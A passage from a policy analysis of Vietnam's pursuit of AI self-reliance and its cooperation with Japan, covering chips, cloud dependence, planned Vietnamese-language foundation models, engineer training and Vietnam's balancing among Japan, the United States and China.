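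Vietnam's government is trying to increase the supply of data. It plans a national AI database inside the National Data Centre, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Viet Nam to establish national AI development fund for 2026-2027 period* (2026). The ministry will set the data standards, and the Ministry of Public Security will build the centre's infrastructure. VnEconomy's *Vietnam aims to join top 30 global nations in data and AI* (2026) reports that Vietnam aims to master at least 80% of the core technologies and products for managing and protecting data by 2045. Even meeting that target would leave room for foreign products.

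Vietnam is making faster progress on data centres. The first National Data Centre opened in August 2025, and Viettel, VNPT, FPT, CMC and VNG have been opening their own, according to VietNamNet. These centres keep data in the country, but the companies still need foreign chips to train large models in them.

Vietnam's greatest shortage may be skilled people. In resolutions cited by Tran, the party acknowledges that the education system does not yet produce enough highly skilled workers and that most private companies have weak technological capacity. In August 2026 the government approved a separate programme to train an AI workforce by 2030, partly to increase technological self-reliance, according to VNA's *National programme on AI human resources development approved* (2026). Universities can teach many students basic skills within four years, but few employers in Vietnam can give engineers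 experience running large model-training projects.

Leading foreign models already handle Vietnamese well, so language alone doesn't justify a national model. A hospital or court whose files cannot leave the building might need a model that runs on its own computers. A local model might also handle Vietnamese law and regional speech better, or cost less to use. But officials could use the demand for "Vietnamese culture" to justify a model that refuses to discuss political criticism. Neither Vietnam nor Japan has published a rule on what their planned joint models may refuse to answer.

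### The workshop's argument, step by step

At the October workshop, Nguyen Thi Ngoc Trang argued that self-reliance must go together with international cooperation. Her reported remarks, in both Tuoi Tre News and Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, move directly from AI's importance to this conclusion. A fuller version needs five premises, of which she stated only the first:

1. AI will change how Vietnam is governed and how its economy grows.
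2. A country should have some control over a technology that important.
3. Vietnam does not yet have all the knowledge, equipment and experience it needs for that control.
4. Other countries have them and are willing to share.
5. What they share will add to Vietnam's own capacity instead of taking its place.

Hardly anyone in either government would dispute the first three claims. The fourth is partly true. Foreign universities train Vietnamese researchers and some companies publish their models, but no leading developer shares everything it knows about building its best model.

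The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which is true of some kinds of cooperation and false of others. A Vietnamese doctoral student who learns in Osaka how to train a speech model can train another one in Da Nang without asking anybody. A ministry that rents a finished speech service from an Osaka company gets a useful tool, but its staff may not learn how to build or repair it. The same joint statement could list both arrangements as "AI cooperation".

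*Tự chủ AI* (Như Quỳnh, 2026) reports that foreign experts at Vietnam's Autumn Economic Forum in October 2026 advised the country to decide first which capabilities are essential, and to use cooperation to gain access to infrastructure, models and computing power. Vietnam might, for instance, accept imported chips but insist on being able to test any model in Vietnamese and to move public data between suppliers.

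### Chips, cloud services and foreign base models

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponized interdependence" for a government's use of its central place in a network to cut others off or watch them. AI offers opportunities to do both.

| Part | Who supplies it | What could go wrong | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mostly Nvidia, using factories in Taiwan | The United States restricts exports | Chips already delivered keep working for years |
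| Cloud services | Mostly American companies, with some Vietnamese ones | The supplier raises prices, suspends service or must give data to its government | A copy of the data with another supplier, and a rehearsed move |
| Model used online | Mostly American and Chinese developers | The developer changes or withdraws it | Tests that show quickly whether another model can do the job |
| Downloaded model | Mostly Chinese and American developers | The developer stops releasing new versions, or the model has hidden flaws | A stored copy, and staff who can examine and retrain it |

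Vietnam came close to losing unrestricted access to advanced AI chips in 2025. That January, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of these chips to most countries, including Vietnam, while largely exempting Japan and 17 other allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. Vietnam did nothing to prompt the rule and had little to do with its withdrawal.

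Data held by a foreign cloud provider can be subject to foreign law even when the data centre is in Vietnam. Amazon was considering a very large regional data centre in the country in May 2026, according to VJST's *Minister Vu Hai Quan proposed three directions to promote cooperation on AI* (2026). The centre would bring machines and jobs to Vietnam, but American law can require an American company to hand over data it controls even when it stores that data abroad. A ministry using the centre would therefore have to consider the laws of both countries.

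A downloaded base model gives Vietnam more independence because its developer cannot switch off a copy running in Hanoi, and Vietnamese engineers can adapt it. But they usually cannot see what text the developer trained it on, and Vietnam will fall behind unless somebody releases a better model.

Japan can help with only some of this. It makes machines and materials that chip factories need, and it has experienced engineers and good universities. But Japanese companies also buy Nvidia's chips and rent American cloud services, and the country's deficit in digital services was more than 6 trillion yen in 2024. If the United States limited Nvidia's exports, a Vietnamese project using those chips through a Japanese partner could suffer too.

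The Vietnamese company FPT runs an "AI Factory" in Japan, which rents out computing power and tools for developing models. FPT (2026) states that it built the service on Nvidia technology and works with Sumitomo Corporation and SBI Holdings to promote "Sovereign AI" there. FPT is therefore selling Japanese customers independence through a service that relies on American chips. The customers do gain some control over where their data is and who handles it, which may be what most of them want.

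### What Vietnam and Japan plan to build

In May 2026 the prime ministers agreed on a plan for native-language and sector-specific foundation models. A foundation model is a large general model that developers adapt for many tasks, and a sector-specific one might specialise in factories, hospitals or farming. The governments have announced no budget, lead company or completion date for the plan, which has not yet produced a model.

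Japan's offer of computing power and know-how could increase Vietnam's autonomy, depending on its terms. If Vietnamese engineers help train the model and may keep the weights, the code and the data, they can continue the work without Japan. If they only get access to a model running in a Japanese data centre, Vietnam will depend on another foreign supplier. The published documents don't settle who would own the results.

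Japan is also helping Cambodia in this way. In January 2026 the two countries signed a memorandum on a large language model for Khmer, according to Jiji Press. That memorandum is about one product, so outsiders will be able to see whether the partners deliver it. The May 2026 memorandum with Vietnam covers several subjects, including language models.

Cooperation on research and training has more clearly defined partners and funding, mostly through NEXUS, although its projects with Vietnam have so far been on semiconductors. On 3 September 2026, Le Xuan Dinh, a deputy science minister, asked a visiting committee of Japan's lower house to support Vietnam's "sovereign AI capabilities" and Vietnamese-language models. Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam seeks Japan's support in developing strategic technologies* (2026) reports that he also wanted to make NEXUS an annual arrangement, extend it to AI, new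 materials, renewable energy and biomedicine, and train more senior engineers.

Dinh's requests match Vietnam's shortages well. But NEXUS has only roughly 100 million dollars for all of ASEAN, while Vietnam hopes for 5 to 7.5 billion a year of investment in AI, so the programme cannot finance Vietnam's strategy. Japan can offer young researchers places in laboratories, where they learn things that Vietnam could not quickly acquire with money alone.

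### What Japan wants

Japan's foreign, communications and economy ministries gave their reasons for working with ASEAN on AI in a one-page outline of the Japan-ASEAN AI Co-Creation Initiative, published on 26 October 2025. They say AI now affects national power and bears directly on security. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Japan, with economic security in mind, should create new markets, help its companies expand abroad and bring ASEAN's growth into the Japanese economy. The three ministries also want to help ASEAN countries become more autonomous in AI.

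They divide the work into four pillars:

- **AI solutions:** a platform for tackling social problems together, and projects between Japan's aid agency and private companies;
- **Rules and governance:** help with national strategies and laws, and cooperation through the Friends Group;
- **People:** training in developing and running AI, job matching, and cooperation on safety, such as cybersecurity;
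- **Foundations:** support for models suited to local languages and cultures, and for linking data.

The Hiroshima AI Process is therefore part of a plan that is also about trade, though this does not mean Japan's interest in safety is insincere. Japanese companies would find it easier to sell in a country whose rules resemble Japan's, and good rules would also make customers there safer. But the ministries' aims could conflict when a safety measure would make a Japanese product more expensive.

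ASEAN's autonomy and Japan's sales can also conflict. A Hanoi hospital with an American supplier becomes less dependent if a Japanese company offers a good alternative, but more dependent if that company stores the hospital's records in a format no other system can read. In a 2020 proposal on economic security, Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party named strategic autonomy and "strategic indispensability" as goals for Japan. Indispensability means that other countries need what Japan makes, which is hard to combine with complete autonomy for Japan's customers.

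Regional politics gives Japan another motive. Jiji Press noted that Japan made its January offer to ASEAN while the United States and China were both increasing their AI presence in Southeast Asia. In May, Takaichi tied the partnership with Vietnam to a "Free and Open Indo-Pacific", Japan's policy for keeping the region's seas and trade open under common rules. The prime ministers also discussed the South China Sea, where Vietnam and China have competing claims, and rare earths, metals for which Japan would like suppliers other than China. Japan benefits if Vietnam can resist Chinese pressure, even if Vietnam also turns down some Japanese requests.

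### Engineers and companies

Japan's economy ministry estimated in 2019 that the country could be short of as many as 790,000 IT workers by 2030 if demand grew quickly. The ministry made this estimate before AI could write much software, but Japan's population is still ageing and shrinking, so companies have good reason to look abroad for engineers.

About 570,000 Vietnamese had jobs in Japan in October 2024, more than any other foreign nationality, mostly in factories, construction, care and services. More than 60 Vietnamese software companies are also in the Japanese market, including FPT. Do Van Khac, chief executive of FPT's Japanese branch, said the branch brought in about 45% of the group's "global revenue" in 2025. He probably meant revenue from foreign markets, since FPT also has large businesses in Vietnam.

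FPT's income from Japan can pay for research at home, and its engineers learn from demanding customers. But a company that earns so much in one foreign market is vulnerable to a recession there or to a fall in the price of programming. AI tools increase the second risk because they can do much of the routine work that Japanese firms have outsourced. This helps explain why Vu Hai Quan urged companies at the October forum in Tokyo to move into research and product development.

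Job matching under the Co-Creation Initiative could also work against Vietnam's strategy. Suppose Japan trains 100 Vietnamese AI engineers and 80 of them take jobs in Tokyo. Japan eases its shortage and the engineers earn more, but Vietnam gains only 20 people towards its target of 10,000. Some of the 80 may return later with experience they could not have got at home. The two governments could track and publish how many trainees work in Vietnam five years after finishing, which would measure Vietnam's gain better than the number trained.

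### What Vietnam asked of the United States and China

Vietnam made its AI proposals to three partners within four months. Vu Hai Quan spoke at a meeting of American and ASEAN ministers in Singapore on 20 May 2026. Dinh talked with the Japanese lawmakers two weeks before Hoang Minh spoke at a meeting with Chinese and ASEAN officials in Nanning, in southern China, on 17 September.

| Subject | United States | China | Japan |
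|---|---|---|---|
| People | Skills in AI, chips, big data and high-performance computing | Training and exchanges of experts | Senior engineers and strategic technology experts |
| Infrastructure | Control over AI infrastructure; safe networks, data centres and undersea cables | Not among the three proposals | Not among the three priorities |
| Models | Not among the three proposals | Not among the three proposals | Sovereign AI and Vietnamese-language models |
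| Governance and safety | Better laws and institutions | Policy dialogue; joint research, testing and assessment of AI safety | Not among the three priorities |
| Business | A place for Vietnamese firms in American AI programmes | Help for smaller firms to use AI safely | Joint projects between companies |

Vietnam asked each partner for something that partner has. American companies dominate cloud computing, and Google and Amazon expressed interest in doing more in Vietnam. Dinh's request to Japan focused on research and people.

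The column on China is more surprising because it includes a more specific proposal on safety testing than any Vietnamese official reportedly made to Japan that autumn. Viet Nam News reported that Hoang Minh proposed sharing risk assessment methods and experience with technical standards, taking account of language, culture and data sovereignty. The audiences partly explain the difference, since Dinh was speaking to a committee on education and science, while the meeting in Nanning was about AI governance. ASEAN had also already agreed in January to work with Japan on safety benchmarks. Still, Japan has no special claim to be Vietnam's partner on AI safety.

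Vietnam also held talks with both China and Japan, which are rivals, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in Chengdu, China, in July 2026. Vu Hai Quan met China's industry and technology minister, Li Lecheng, and Japan's vice-minister Imagawa. Both talks were about communications technology and AI, and the Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology reports no concrete result from either.

### Whether other partners weaken the work with Japan

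Scholars of Southeast Asian diplomacy have long debated this kind of balancing, usually in connection with defence. In *Meeting the China Challenge*, Evelyn Goh (2005) described countries in the region as seeking a middle position to avoid choosing one power at another's obvious expense. In *Vietnam's Hedging Strategy against China since Normalization*, Le Hong Hiep (2013) showed how Vietnam combines trade and talks with China with stronger armed forces and closer ties to other powers. On Le's account, Vietnam's work with China gives it a reason to want Japan as a partner too.

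Derek Grossman (2020), in a RAND study of Vietnam's response to competition between the United States and China, pointed out the limits of this policy. Vietnam wants closer security ties with Washington but holds back to avoid antagonising Beijing. For the same reason, it might avoid any AI project with Japan that looked directed against China. None of the three wrote about AI cooperation with Japan, so applying their views to it is an inference.

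Vietnam's work with other partners should do little harm to most of its current cooperation with Japan. Japan publishes its guides to AI testing, so it loses nothing if Vietnamese officials discuss them with Chinese colleagues. Vietnam could test the same model with Japanese and Chinese methods and keep whichever finds more faults. Vietnam also gains bargaining power, since a Japanese company is likely to offer better terms when it has competitors.

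Sensitive information may be harder to share. If Japanese testers found a way to make a widely used model help with attacks on power stations, they would want to know who in Hanoi could read their report and whether it might reach another government. They might share less with Vietnam than with a military ally. The two ministries could reduce that problem by agreeing in advance who may see such reports and when the reports may be passed on.

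Older ties also give Japan some protection against competition. An expert in Viet Nam News' *Mutual trust, commitment to cooperation tie Việt Nam and Japan* (2026) emphasises connections among people, universities, businesses and expert communities, as well as diplomacy. A Vietnamese engineer who studied in Japan and works for Japanese clients will not drop those contacts just because a minister signs an agreement with China. Staff time also limits how much Vietnam can do with each partner. The same small group of officials has to prepare for meetings with every partner. In the last week of October 2026 they had a workshop with Japan, one with China and an international dialogue on AI capabilities, all in Quang Ninh, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam strengthens inter-regional cooperation on enhancing AI capabilities* (2026).
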